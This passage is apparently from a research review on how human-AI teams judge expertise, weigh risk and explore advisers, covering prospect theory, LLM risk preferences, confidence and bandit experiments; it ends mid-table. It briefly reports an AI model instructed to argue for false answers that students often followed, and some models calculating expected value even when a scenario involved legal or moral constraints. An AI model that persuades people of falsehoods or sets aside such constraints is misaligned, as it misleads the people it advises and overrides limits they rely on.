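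The evidence that weaker members are worse at spotting experts is less solid. Askarisichani and colleagues measured how unequally each member divided the chips by adding up the squared differences from an equal split:

D_i = Σ_j (M_ij − 1/4)²,

where M_ij is the share of chips that member i gave to member j. More accurate members had higher scores, which fits the idea that they see differences in ability that others miss. But an extra 20 percentage points of accuracy raised the predicted score by only 0.014, from about 0.135 for an average member. The sum also includes the chips that members gave themselves, so a strong member who kept 60 chips would score highly without having recognised anybody else's expertise.

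The researchers turned these findings into a model of how influence changes between rounds. In its simplest version,

new M_ij = (1 − τ) × old M_ij + τ × y_j,

where y_j is member j's share of the team's total accuracy and τ, which they set at 0.4, is the speed of adjustment. In the example team, the strongest member's share is 70/213, so everybody would eventually give that person 33 chips. To allow for weaker members' flatter appraisals, another version replaces y_j with y_i y_j + (1 − y_i)/4. The strongest member then ends up giving themselves 28 chips, while the weakest gives them 26. The full model also multiplies each person's accuracy by their weight on themselves, so that confident people seem more expert than they are.

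The full model was the best of the three at predicting influence several rounds ahead. From the fourth round on, it predicted the next round little better than assuming no change would, because appraisals had mostly settled. By then, members had seen only about 20 answers from each teammate. For a teammate who got 14 of those right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy would be nearly 40 percentage points wide, so some teams may have settled on the wrong expert.

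### When the adviser is an AI

If a team consults an AI agent on 16 of 45 questions and splits those 16 equally among four agents, it sees only four answers from each, too few to tell a good agent from a mediocre one. In the thirty-team experiment, teams judged their members well but their AI agents badly.

With so little evidence, people rely heavily on their prior expectations, and they tend to expect AI to do well. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Without feedback, they thought on average that the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, and that the other person had answered 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic.

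Other participants learned the true scores after each set. They did most of their adjusting within four to six sets, or 48 to 72 answers. A team usually sees far fewer answers from an agent it consults only occasionally. Even after 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than they rated people who had performed similarly.

Learning is much harder without outcome feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

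In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. If it had been right every time before, 95% of students switched to its answer, compared with 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose a question on which each student felt unsure. They calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

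Jones and colleagues ran three more experiments. In their overall summary, people with feedback followed a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the AI's track record did not help people avoid wrong advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations without explicit feedback, also found no overall sign of learning.

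Even with feedback, people can be slow to revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the contents of pictures. After every question, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with the beta formula. To find each person's S, they had asked beforehand what the person would believe after one right or wrong answer. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula implied.

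Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about as far as the formula predicted. Some people may have ignored the feedback, while others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving a slider. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to assume that S was 10 in about a third of the cases they compared.

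An AI's accuracy on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, yet people carry their beliefs about it from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but people who believed it was 10 points higher at the end of one task believed it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

Such generalising works better for human teammates than for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which people predicted well how another person would do on one task from how they had done on another, but predicted poorly for a language model. The paper also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect AI to struggle with tasks that people find hard. A quiz team that sees an agent solve a difficult physics problem may therefore trust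 it too much on an easy question about a local festival.

Chat gives members a sense of how sure their teammates are, but an agent that returns only an answer gives no such clue. Some AI systems state their confidence as a percentage, but this can mislead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, even after repeated failures, although some became much less so with experience. People can learn to correct for misleading confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was right and immediately found out. Their guesses improved steadily, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A team that consults an agent only four times has little chance to learn this.

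People may also trust an AI because it behaves like them. Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, asked 20 people to allocate supplies in a simulated pandemic with different AI partners. Participants gave a median trust rating of 75% to an AI that imitated earlier human players and 65% to a standard one, even though teams did better with the standard one. The study is small and preliminary.

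Skilled teams with regular feedback can learn fairly well whose judgement to trust. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), nine teams of experienced players competed in quiz tournaments and picked AI teammates from 16 agents with accuracies between 30% and 80%. The teams initially knew only the agents' nicknames and had to judge them from their play. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, so teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

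Teams decided which agents to mute mainly from the agents' recent accuracy. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and that these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every answer. Teams tended to mute agents late, with 73% of mutings coming after the ideal moment. Some delay is unavoidable, because teams have to see an agent make mistakes before they have reason to mute it. The agents' stated confidence was less useful than their recent accuracy. When people and AI disagreed on questions that teams discussed with their agents, stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right.

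### Inferring what teammates believe

Besides looking at track records, people judge advice by working out what others know from what they say, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) built a Bayesian model of this process and tested it on chat logs from 29 teams of five people. Each team had to solve an imaginary art theft with five suspects. Each member had one clue that everyone had and one private clue, so they had to share what they knew.

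In the model, each person has a set of probabilities for the suspects, based on their own clues. They also keep a separate set for each teammate they can talk to, which represents what that teammate seems to believe. When a teammate writes that it might be suspect 4, the person raises the probability of suspect 4 in that teammate's set. Their final belief in a suspect *s* is proportional to

p_own(s) × [p_1(s) × p_2(s) × …]^α,

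where p_1, p_2 and so on are the teammates' apparent beliefs. The exponent α shows how much use the person makes of them. Suppose there are only two suspects, and a person thinks the first is 60% likely to be guilty while their one teammate seems to think 20%. With α = 0, the person ignores the teammate and stays at 60%. With α = 0.5 they move to 43%, and with α = 1, which gives both beliefs equal weight, to 27%. Multiplying the beliefs treats them as independent, so the model can count the clue that everybody shares more than once.

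People named the right culprit 66.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the model when it was given the same messages and used its best settings. People did worse when they had more teammates to talk to, whereas the model did better, which suggests that people had trouble keeping track of many messages. Westby and Riedl also conclude that people gave too little weight to ambiguous clues.

In a simulation, AI assistants compared what one person knew with what each teammate seemed to believe, and passed on the most useful message. This raised the model's accuracy to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for messages chosen at random. No real team received these messages, and people might have ignored them.

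Unlike a track record, this kind of inference works from the first message and without anyone revealing the correct answer, so it could help with judgemental questions and one-off decisions. But the model gives every teammate the same α, so it cannot identify one who is often wrong. Westby and Riedl suggest adding this ability.

What an AI adviser writes may also be a poor guide to whether the adviser is right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded 76% of students in the final conversation when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

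## How groups weigh gains, losses and odds

Once a group has judged its members and advisers, it can estimate its chance of being right. It then has to decide whether that chance justifies the risk of being wrong. Two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to take the risk, because one minds losing more than the other.

### Expected value and prospect theory

The expected value of a prospect is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

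p_1 × x_1 + p_2 × x_2 + …

Somebody who always picks the option with the highest expected value is risk-neutral. In the opening quiz, a risk-neutral team answers whenever it is more than one-third likely to be right. Risk neutrality suits a team that plays many rounds, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average for more certainty, while a risk-seeking person accepts a lower average for a chance at a bigger prize.

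Most people do not simply maximise expected value. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory, describes what they do instead. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their current score. A gain of *x* has a subjective value of

x^α,

and a loss of *x* has a subjective value of

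−λ × x^α.

The exponent α sets the curvature. If α is below one, each extra point matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion here, not information overlap as it did earlier. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With these values, losing 5 points feels about as bad as winning 12.6 points feels good.

People also treat probabilities as if they were less extreme than they are. A common formula for this comes from the economist Drazen Prelec:

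w(p) = exp(−(log 1/p)^γ),

where the logarithm is the natural one. There is no distortion when γ is 1. Suppose γ is 0.65 and the true chance is 10%. Then log 1/p is 2.30, raising it to the power 0.65 gives 1.72, and exp(−1.72) is about 0.18. A 10% chance therefore feels like 18%.

| True probability | Felt probability (γ = 0.65) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 95% |

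A probability and its decision weight, w, are equal at about 37%. The extra weight on rare events helps explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. The 1992 revision of prospect theory applies w to the chance of a gain at least as large, or a loss at least as large, as the one being weighed. This matters only if a prospect has several possible gains or several possible losses.

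The quiz has one of each, a gain of 10 points and a loss of 5, so answering has a subjective value of

w(p) × 10^0.88 − w(1 − p) × 2.25 × 5^0.88.

For a team that is 60% likely to be right, this comes to 3.98 − 3.61 = 0.37, so answering is barely worthwhile. Below about 57%, a team with these parameters would pass. Loss aversion accounts for most of the difference between that threshold and the risk-neutral one of 33%, since the threshold would still be 55% if the team weighted probabilities accurately. A team that passes when it has a 50% chance of being right gives up an average of 2.5 points. If λ were 1.5 instead of 2.25, the threshold would drop to 43% and that team would answer.

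### How discussion changes the appetite for risk

Psychologists have used choice dilemmas to study risk-taking in groups. In a typical one, somebody with a secure job could join a new company that pays far more but may fail. Each participant states the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the move. The group then discusses the case, and researchers compare the average answer before and after the discussion. A difference is called a choice shift.

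In 1961, James Stoner found that groups accepted more risk than their members had, on average, when deciding individually. Later studies also found shifts towards caution, so groups are not always bolder. One explanation is that members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that they compare themselves with the others and adjust to avoid seeming timid or reckless.

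The sociologist Noah Friedkin proposed that shifts come from unequal influence. Suppose Ana requires a 70% chance of success and Ben 40%, for an average of 55%. If Ana has two-thirds of the influence, as in the earlier example, repeated averaging takes them both to 60%, a shift towards caution. If Ben has two-thirds, they end up at 50%, a shift towards risk. With equal influence, their average stays at 55%.

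The group's average can also shift without agreement. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which people partly hold on to their first opinions, Ana would stop at about 69% and Ben at about 46%. Their average would rise from 55% to 57.5% because Ben moves more than Ana.

Friedkin's account explains why shifts go in both directions, and researchers can test it by measuring influence. But a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest starting positions. If three members start out willing to accept a 40%, 35% and 30% chance of success and all end up accepting 20%, something other than averaging must have moved them, such as one member raising an argument the others had not considered.

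An AI adviser could affect either process. If it estimated the new company's chance of success, members who already agreed with the estimate might gain influence. Askarisichani and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether such estimates change people's attitudes to risk over a series of decisions.

### People alone, before discussion and after it

Askarisichani and colleagues also describe experiments by members of their group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that measured attitudes to risk in more detail. Participants first chose between pairs of gambles alone, then joined a group and answered more questions before and after a discussion. The researchers estimated each person's prospect-theory parameters at all three stages. Prospect theory predicted the choices people made alone better than expected utility theory or rules that only maximised gains or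 minimised losses.

In a group, people became less risk-averse and more sensitive to increases in gains and losses, which corresponds to a higher α. For example, doubling a prize raises its subjective value by 52% if α is 0.6, but by 84% if α is 0.88. How much a person changed was related to their starting parameters.

Members also became more alike. In most groups, members' parameters differed most when people were alone, less once they had joined the group, and least after discussion. People whom the group influenced more tended to end up further from their original attitude. Most of the movement came in the first rounds of discussion, which fits Friedkin's account.

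These results warrant caution, partly because the review gives the direction of the changes but not their size. People always made their choices alone first, so some of the change before discussion may have come from practice with gambles rather than from the group. Also, when an estimate is unusually high or low by chance, the next one tends to be closer to the average. This would make changes seem related to starting values even if nobody's attitude had changed.

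Prospect theory's parameters can be hard to estimate. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, fitted two versions of the theory to the choices of the same 360 people. The estimated curvature was 0.04, which is extreme, in one version and 0.87 in the other, although both versions fitted the choices about equally well. A change in a fitted parameter is therefore weaker evidence than a change in people's choices.

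If discussion does reduce loss aversion, a quiz team should benefit, because its threshold for answering moves from 57% towards the 33% that maximises its average score. This assumes that the team estimates its chances accurately. A team that thinks it is 50% likely to be right when the true figure is 25% loses an average of 1.25 points each time it answers, and greater loss aversion would have kept it from answering. Researchers therefore have to study attitudes to risk and appraisals together, as Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022) do in *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*.

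### How AI advisers treat risk

Recent language models mostly do not share people's aversion to losses, even though they learn from human writing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated loss aversion (λ) at between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. The paper cites human figures of 2.25 and, from a recent meta-analysis, 1.96. The models' choices largely followed expected value, but prospect theory was still the best fit for eight of the nine because it captured small departures from expected value.

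Models have also become more risk-neutral over time. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as a gamble. For a person with α at 0.88 and γ at 0.65, it would be about 8.2 tokens for this gamble. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. GPT-5.6 was effectively risk-neutral, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a model that switches to the sure amount at 10 scores about 9.5.

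Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Some, including GPT-5.6, did this even when a scenario involved legal or moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse and its choices depended more on the setting, but it was less stable. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. This difference in presentation did not affect three other leading models. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose.

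All of these gambles had even odds, so they cannot show whether models overweight small probabilities. A model's choices between token gambles may also be a poor predictor of how it would manage a budget.

Training makes a large difference to how language models choose between risky options. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models a small set of choices designed to bring out human departures from expected value. The leading models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The order of the options also affected conversational models' choices, as did describing outcomes as gains or as losses. People were less sensitive to the gain or loss wording.

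The researchers stated the odds and payoff of some gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100, and presented others as a list of past payoffs. Conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value when they saw a list, while the leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately. A team that gives a model an adviser's past results could therefore get different advice than if it had given the adviser's success rate.

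At least one test has found language models to be risk-averse rather than risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. One investment might return 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were willing to give up some return for a steadier investment, but how much depended on which company had made the model.

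The two kinds of test differ in ways that could explain this. The models in the investment study had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not work anything out in writing first. The choice between return and stability also depends on the investor's preferences, which the models were not given. Changing an option's position, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the first two, could also change how strongly a model favoured one investment over the other.

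Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. Describing the user may not be enough to achieve this. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that assigning a model an age or gender did not appear to change its attitude to risk, although people's attitudes differ by age and gender.

These differences matter when an AI recommends an action. If a quiz team is 45% sure of its answer, a risk-neutral AI will tell it to answer and a loss-averse team will want to pass, even though both have the odds right. The team could instead ask the AI for a probability and apply its own attitude to risk, but this works only if the probability is reliable.

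### Whether confidence guides an AI's choices

An AI that acts for a group should become more careful as mistakes become more expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a scoring rule like the quiz's. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost *c* points, and passing scored zero. A model with confidence *q* should answer when q − (1 − q)c is at least zero, or

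q ≥ c / (1 + c).

The quiz corresponds to *c* = 0.5. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when *c* is 10, and at least 99% confident when *c* is 100.

The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed little.

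The researchers then used the formula to decide whether to answer or pass, based on the models' stated confidence. On very difficult exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model hadn't used in its own decisions. The model would still have scored higher by always passing, which earns zero, because it was often confident about wrong answers.

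In a different experiment, models did respond to risk. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some prompts warned that wrongly giving one of the answers carried a high risk. All three models became less inclined to give that answer.

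The two results are compatible. Models in the first experiment could be careful only by not answering, which training may discourage, whereas those in the second could choose the other answer. The models also differed, and most of those in the first experiment were small or are now outdated.

Servajean and Servajean also measured how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They compared this with the best separation possible given each model's ability at the task. The models achieved more than half of this limit on every task but never reached it.

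High confidence may be a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then either passed the answer on to an imaginary user or said they did not know. Their confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was correct. A model can therefore answer more readily when its confidence is high, yet not require higher confidence when the stakes rise. A group can avoid this problem by deciding for itself how confident the model must be before its answer is used, preferably after checking the model's confidence against its past accuracy.

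### When distorted beliefs help a team

People's distorted sense of probability usually worsens the decisions they make alone, but it can sometimes help a team. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) studies a chain of agents, human or AI, in which each agent sees the decisions of those before it.

Suppose 30% of a factory's parts are faulty. An adviser takes a noisy measurement of a part and reports only "faulty" or "sound". A decider hears the report, takes an independent, equally noisy measurement, and makes the final decision. Accepting a faulty part is as bad as rejecting a sound one. Each agent uses Bayes' rule and tries to make its own answer as accurate as possible, but may have a false belief about how common faults are. Each assumes the other shares its belief.

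If the adviser and the decider both know that 30% of parts are faulty, the final decision is wrong 22.14% of the time. The error rate is lowest, at 21.86%, when the adviser believes 38% are faulty and the decider believes 23% are.

The adviser's false belief helps because a report of "faulty" or "sound" leaves out most of what the adviser measured. An adviser who knows that faults are uncommon reports one only when the measurement is striking, which happens for 17% of parts. An adviser who believes that 38% of parts are faulty reports a fault for 26% of them. This raises the adviser's error rate from 25.3% to 26.2%, but the decider hears about more doubtful cases and can check them against a second measurement. The decider's lower estimate of the fault rate then compensates for the extra false alarms.

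The gain is small, about three fewer mistakes per thousand parts. Letting the adviser pass on its actual measurement would help much more, reducing the decider's error rate to about 20.4% if both agents knew the true fault rate. Deliberately false beliefs are therefore useful mainly where communication is limited to a yes or no.

The adviser's ideal belief about the chance of a fault is higher than the true probability when faults are rare and lower when they are common, much like Prelec's curve for people. Seo and colleagues compared the ideal beliefs with the closest Prelec curves, using a version that can cross the true probability at 50% instead of 37%. When the adviser had the less noisy measurement, beliefs that followed these curves raised the error rate by at most 0.09 percentage points above the minimum, compared with up to 0.39 points for beliefs that matched the true probability.

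The result reverses when the decider has a much better measurement than the adviser. With the closest curves, the loss is then up to 1.87 percentage points, compared with 0.60 with true beliefs. Seo and colleagues conclude that an AI that is less noisy than a person should advise that person, while a noisier AI should perhaps make the final decision after hearing from the person. They suggest the second arrangement because human beliefs are poorly suited to the role of final decider when the decider has a much better measurement.

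*Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (Seo, Raman and Varshney, 2019) studies networks in which several advisers report separately to one decider, and makes similar assumptions about how the agents reason. With two advisers and a true fault rate of 30%, the final error rate is 19.76% if everybody knows the true fault rate. It falls to 19.18% if the advisers believe the fault rate is about 40% and the decider believes it is about 74%.

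The decider does best by believing faults are more common than they are, because it makes two mistakes that nearly cancel. It overestimates the fault rate, but it also assumes the advisers share that belief. It therefore expects them to report faults freely and gives too much weight to a report of "sound". The table shows the probability of a fault the decider reaches before using its own measurement, and the probability it would have reached if it had known the true fault rate and how the advisers decide.

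| Advisers reporting a fault | Decider with the false belief | Fully informed decider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11% | 12% |
| One | 44% | 42% |
| Both | 83% | 79% |

Seo and colleagues suggest having humans advise and an AI decide, since designers can give the AI whatever starting belief works best. If the advisers' distortions followed the best-fitting Prelec curve, the error rate would be at most about 0.15 percentage points above the minimum. As the number of advisers grows, the ideal starting belief for everyone approaches 50%, whatever the true rate, because many independent reports eventually outweigh any starting belief.

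These are mathematical results, and neither paper tests them on people. The curves are the best ones for the team, but a real adviser's distortion may be stronger or weaker. The models assume all measurements have independent errors, although people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. They also leave out loss aversion and any learning from earlier decisions.

Choosing the right false beliefs for a small team also requires knowing the true fault rate. A designer who knows it could instead give the AI the true rate and tell it how its advisers decide. With the same two advisers, the error rate would then be about 19.1%, slightly lower than with the false belief.

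## How people, groups and AI agents explore uncertain options

To weigh its odds, a team needs to know how likely each adviser is to be right, and with unfamiliar AI agents it can learn this only by asking them questions. The multi-armed bandit, the machine learning problem from the opening section, is named after an old nickname for slot machines. Each arm pays out at its own fixed but unknown rate, and the player pulls one arm per round. In the quiz, the arms are the advisers and a payout is a correct answer.

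Researchers measure a player's performance by regret, the amount the player loses on average by not pulling the best arm every time. If the best arm pays μ* on average and there are *T* rounds,

regret = μ* × T − expected total reward.

Suppose two advisers are right 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 questions, a team that always asks the worse one has a regret of 5 correct answers, and a team that tosses a coin to choose an adviser each time has a regret of 2.5.

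### Two rules for choosing whom to ask

Suppose agent A has answered six of a team's eight questions correctly, and agent B has answered one of two. If the team always asks the agent with the better record, it may never return to B, even though two answers are very little evidence of B's accuracy.

The upper-confidence-bound rule deals with this by adding a bonus to the record of an adviser the team knows little about. In the version given by Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, the team asks whichever adviser has the highest value of

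(right answers) / (k + 1) + c × √(log t / (k + 1)).

Here *k* is the number of times the team has asked that adviser, *t* is the number of the current question, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The 1 added to *k* means that the formula also works for an adviser nobody has tried. On the eleventh question, with *c* at 1, the values are:

| | Record | Average | Bonus | Total |
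|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Agent B | 1 of 2 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.23 |

The team therefore asks B. If B is wrong, its total drops to 1.04 and the team goes back to A, whose total is now 1.19. But B's bonus rises slowly, because *t* goes up with every question while B's *k* stays the same. If A continues to get three-quarters of its questions right, the team will try B again after about ten more questions. If *c* were 0.5, the team would have stayed with A on the eleventh question.

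Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead of a bonus. The team describes its beliefs about each adviser with the beta distribution from the section on appraisal. Starting from a uniform prior, A's record gives a = 7 and b = 3, and B's gives a = 2 and b = 2. For each question, the team

1. draws a random accuracy from each adviser's distribution,
2. asks the adviser with the higher draw, and
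3. updates that adviser's distribution with the result.

If the draws are 64% for A and 71% for B, for example, the team asks B. With these records, B has the higher draw 24% of the time, which is also the probability that B is the better adviser. One more wrong answer from B lowers this probability to 12%, and one more right answer raises it to 35%. If B keeps doing badly, the team asks it less and less often but never rules it out.

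Under either rule, regret on a given set of arms grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Neither rule accounts for how many questions are left, which matters a lot in a short quiz. In the opening example, a trial raised the team's average score only if at least three questions remained afterwards.

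Suppose a team has one adviser whose accuracy, *p*, it knows exactly, and a newcomer whose accuracy could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%. Both cost the same to ask. With one question left, the newcomer is worth asking only if *p* is below 50%. With two left, the team can ask the newcomer first and keep it if it is right, since its expected accuracy is then 2/3. If the newcomer is wrong, the team returns to the known adviser. This gives an average of

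1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × p)

right answers, compared with 2p from asking the known adviser twice. The two are equal when *p* is 5/9, or about 56%. The same reasoning, working backwards from the last question, gives the limits for longer quizzes:

| Questions left | Try the newcomer if the known adviser's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 70% |

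A team with a 65% accurate adviser should therefore try the newcomer if ten questions remain, but not if only five do.

### People alone often test for too long

Ding and colleagues studied how people handle this trade-off. In their main experiment, 123 students chose between two arms for 100 or 200 rounds. The arms paid out 40% and 50% of the time for some students and 60% and 40% for others. Students could see their full history and each arm's average so far, and they earned money for every payout.

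On average, students chose the arm with the better record 64.7% of the time, and only two always did so. They chose it more often in later rounds and when the gap between the two records was wide, as would be expected if they were learning. Replications and variations brought the total to 801 people and 109,800 choices, with similar results.

Some of this switching is sensible, so Ding and colleagues needed a way to tell how much was too much. In their model, a person picks the arm with the highest value of

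(right answers) / (k + 1) + ε / (k + 1)^α,

where ε is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The exponent α determines how quickly exploration fades as experience accumulates. After somebody has pulled an arm 99 times, the typical size of the random part is 0.32 if α is 0.25, 0.1 if α is 0.5, and 0.01 if α is 1.

When α is 0.5, the model is a form of Thompson sampling, and this is the best value over a very long run. With lower values, the player wastes rounds on arms that are clearly worse, and regret increases gradually. Higher values are more dangerous, because a few unlucky pulls can make the player avoid the best arm for a very long time. Over 100 or 200 rounds, the best α is somewhat higher than 0.5, because the player has less time to benefit from what they learn.

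Participants reduced their exploration too slowly compared with that benchmark. Ding and colleagues think this was partly due to risk aversion, and that some of the switching was random error. Telling people they have tested enough will not prevent those errors.

Exploration was also easy in these experiments because each trial cost little, feedback was immediate, and the person who did the testing got all the benefit. People are likely to explore too little when a trial is expensive or when someone else benefits from it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models a labour market in which each firm hires once, using shared records of past hires, and picks the candidate who looks best. If firms underestimate a minority group because the first few people hired from it happened to do badly, they stop hiring from it, even though no firm is prejudiced. Nobody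 then gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate.

### Language models commit early

Language models tend towards the opposite error. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. They did not tell the model these rates, but before each choice they showed it how often it had asked each peer and how well the peer had done. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 over 50 rounds and repeated the test 30 times.

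In most runs, the models settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and queried it almost every time after that. An upper-confidence-bound rule given the same task mostly queried the better peer but occasionally queried the other.

The mistake made little difference here because the peers were so similar. Even after 25 questions to each, the worse peer would have the better record about one time in five. A player who tries each peer once and then keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, has a regret of about 2.3 correct answers over 50 rounds. Trying each peer ten times first only reduces this to about 2.0. But if the peers were right 90% and 50% of the time, the regret would be about 6.2 with one trial of each peer and 3.2 with five. Committing after one or two answers therefore loses the most correct answers when advisers differ widely.

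In larger experiments by Choi and colleagues, several agents worked on problems and consulted one another. Models instructed to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than ones that picked a peer at random. Performance improved when a bandit algorithm chose the peers, giving unfamiliar ones a bonus much like the one in the quiz example. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may explore better.

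### Why groups leave the searching to someone else

Exploration is even harder in a group whose members can see one another's results. Krafft et al. (2021) describe it as an informational public goods problem, in which the member who explores bears any losses from exploring alone while everybody benefits from what that member learns.

Suppose four people each have three questions left and choose advisers separately. They all know an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and nobody has tried a newcomer whose accuracy could be anything. Whoever tries the newcomer gives up an average of 0.1 correct answers on that question. If the newcomer gets it right, which has a 50% chance of happening, everyone's estimate of its accuracy rises to 67% and all four can switch to it. The chance to switch gives each person an average of about 0.07 more correct answers over their last two questions. On average,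 the person who runs the trial ends up slightly worse off, while the other three gain. The trial is worth running for the group, which gains about 0.17 correct answers in total, but each member would prefer that someone else run it.

Copying spreads discoveries but discourages people from making them, so it isn't obvious how closely a group should be connected. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman argued from a simulation that loosely connected groups would do better on complex problems because their members would keep trying different things. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this with people in 2012 and found that closely connected groups did better.

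In Mason and Watts's experiment, groups of sixteen people searched a hidden landscape for its highest point. In each of 15 rounds, each person picked a location, learned its payoff, and saw the locations and payoffs of three neighbours. Each group was connected by one of eight networks, which differed in the average number of steps information took to travel between two members. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes. Mason and Watts attributed this to people copying only some of the time and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the groups for them to benefit from fast communication. Later work suggests that the best network depends on how members use what they see, and that regular breaks in communication can be better than constant contact.

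### Sixteen AI agents on the same networks

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the task with AI agents on the same eight networks. Each of the sixteen agents was a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers created 60 new landscapes with payoffs from 0 to 100 and ran 480 games in total.

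For comparison, other groups consisted of Bayesian-optimisation agents. Each agent fitted a smooth statistical map to its own and its neighbours' results to estimate the payoff at every location and the uncertainty of that estimate. One type of agent then picked a location using an upper-confidence-bound rule, while the other picked the location with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far.

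In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, a language-model agent chose the exact centre of the map first, so all sixteen agents usually learned the same thing from their first choice. In another 480 games, He and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first location at random.

| Agents | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 |
|---|---|---|
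| Bayesian optimisation | 97–100 | 91–99% |
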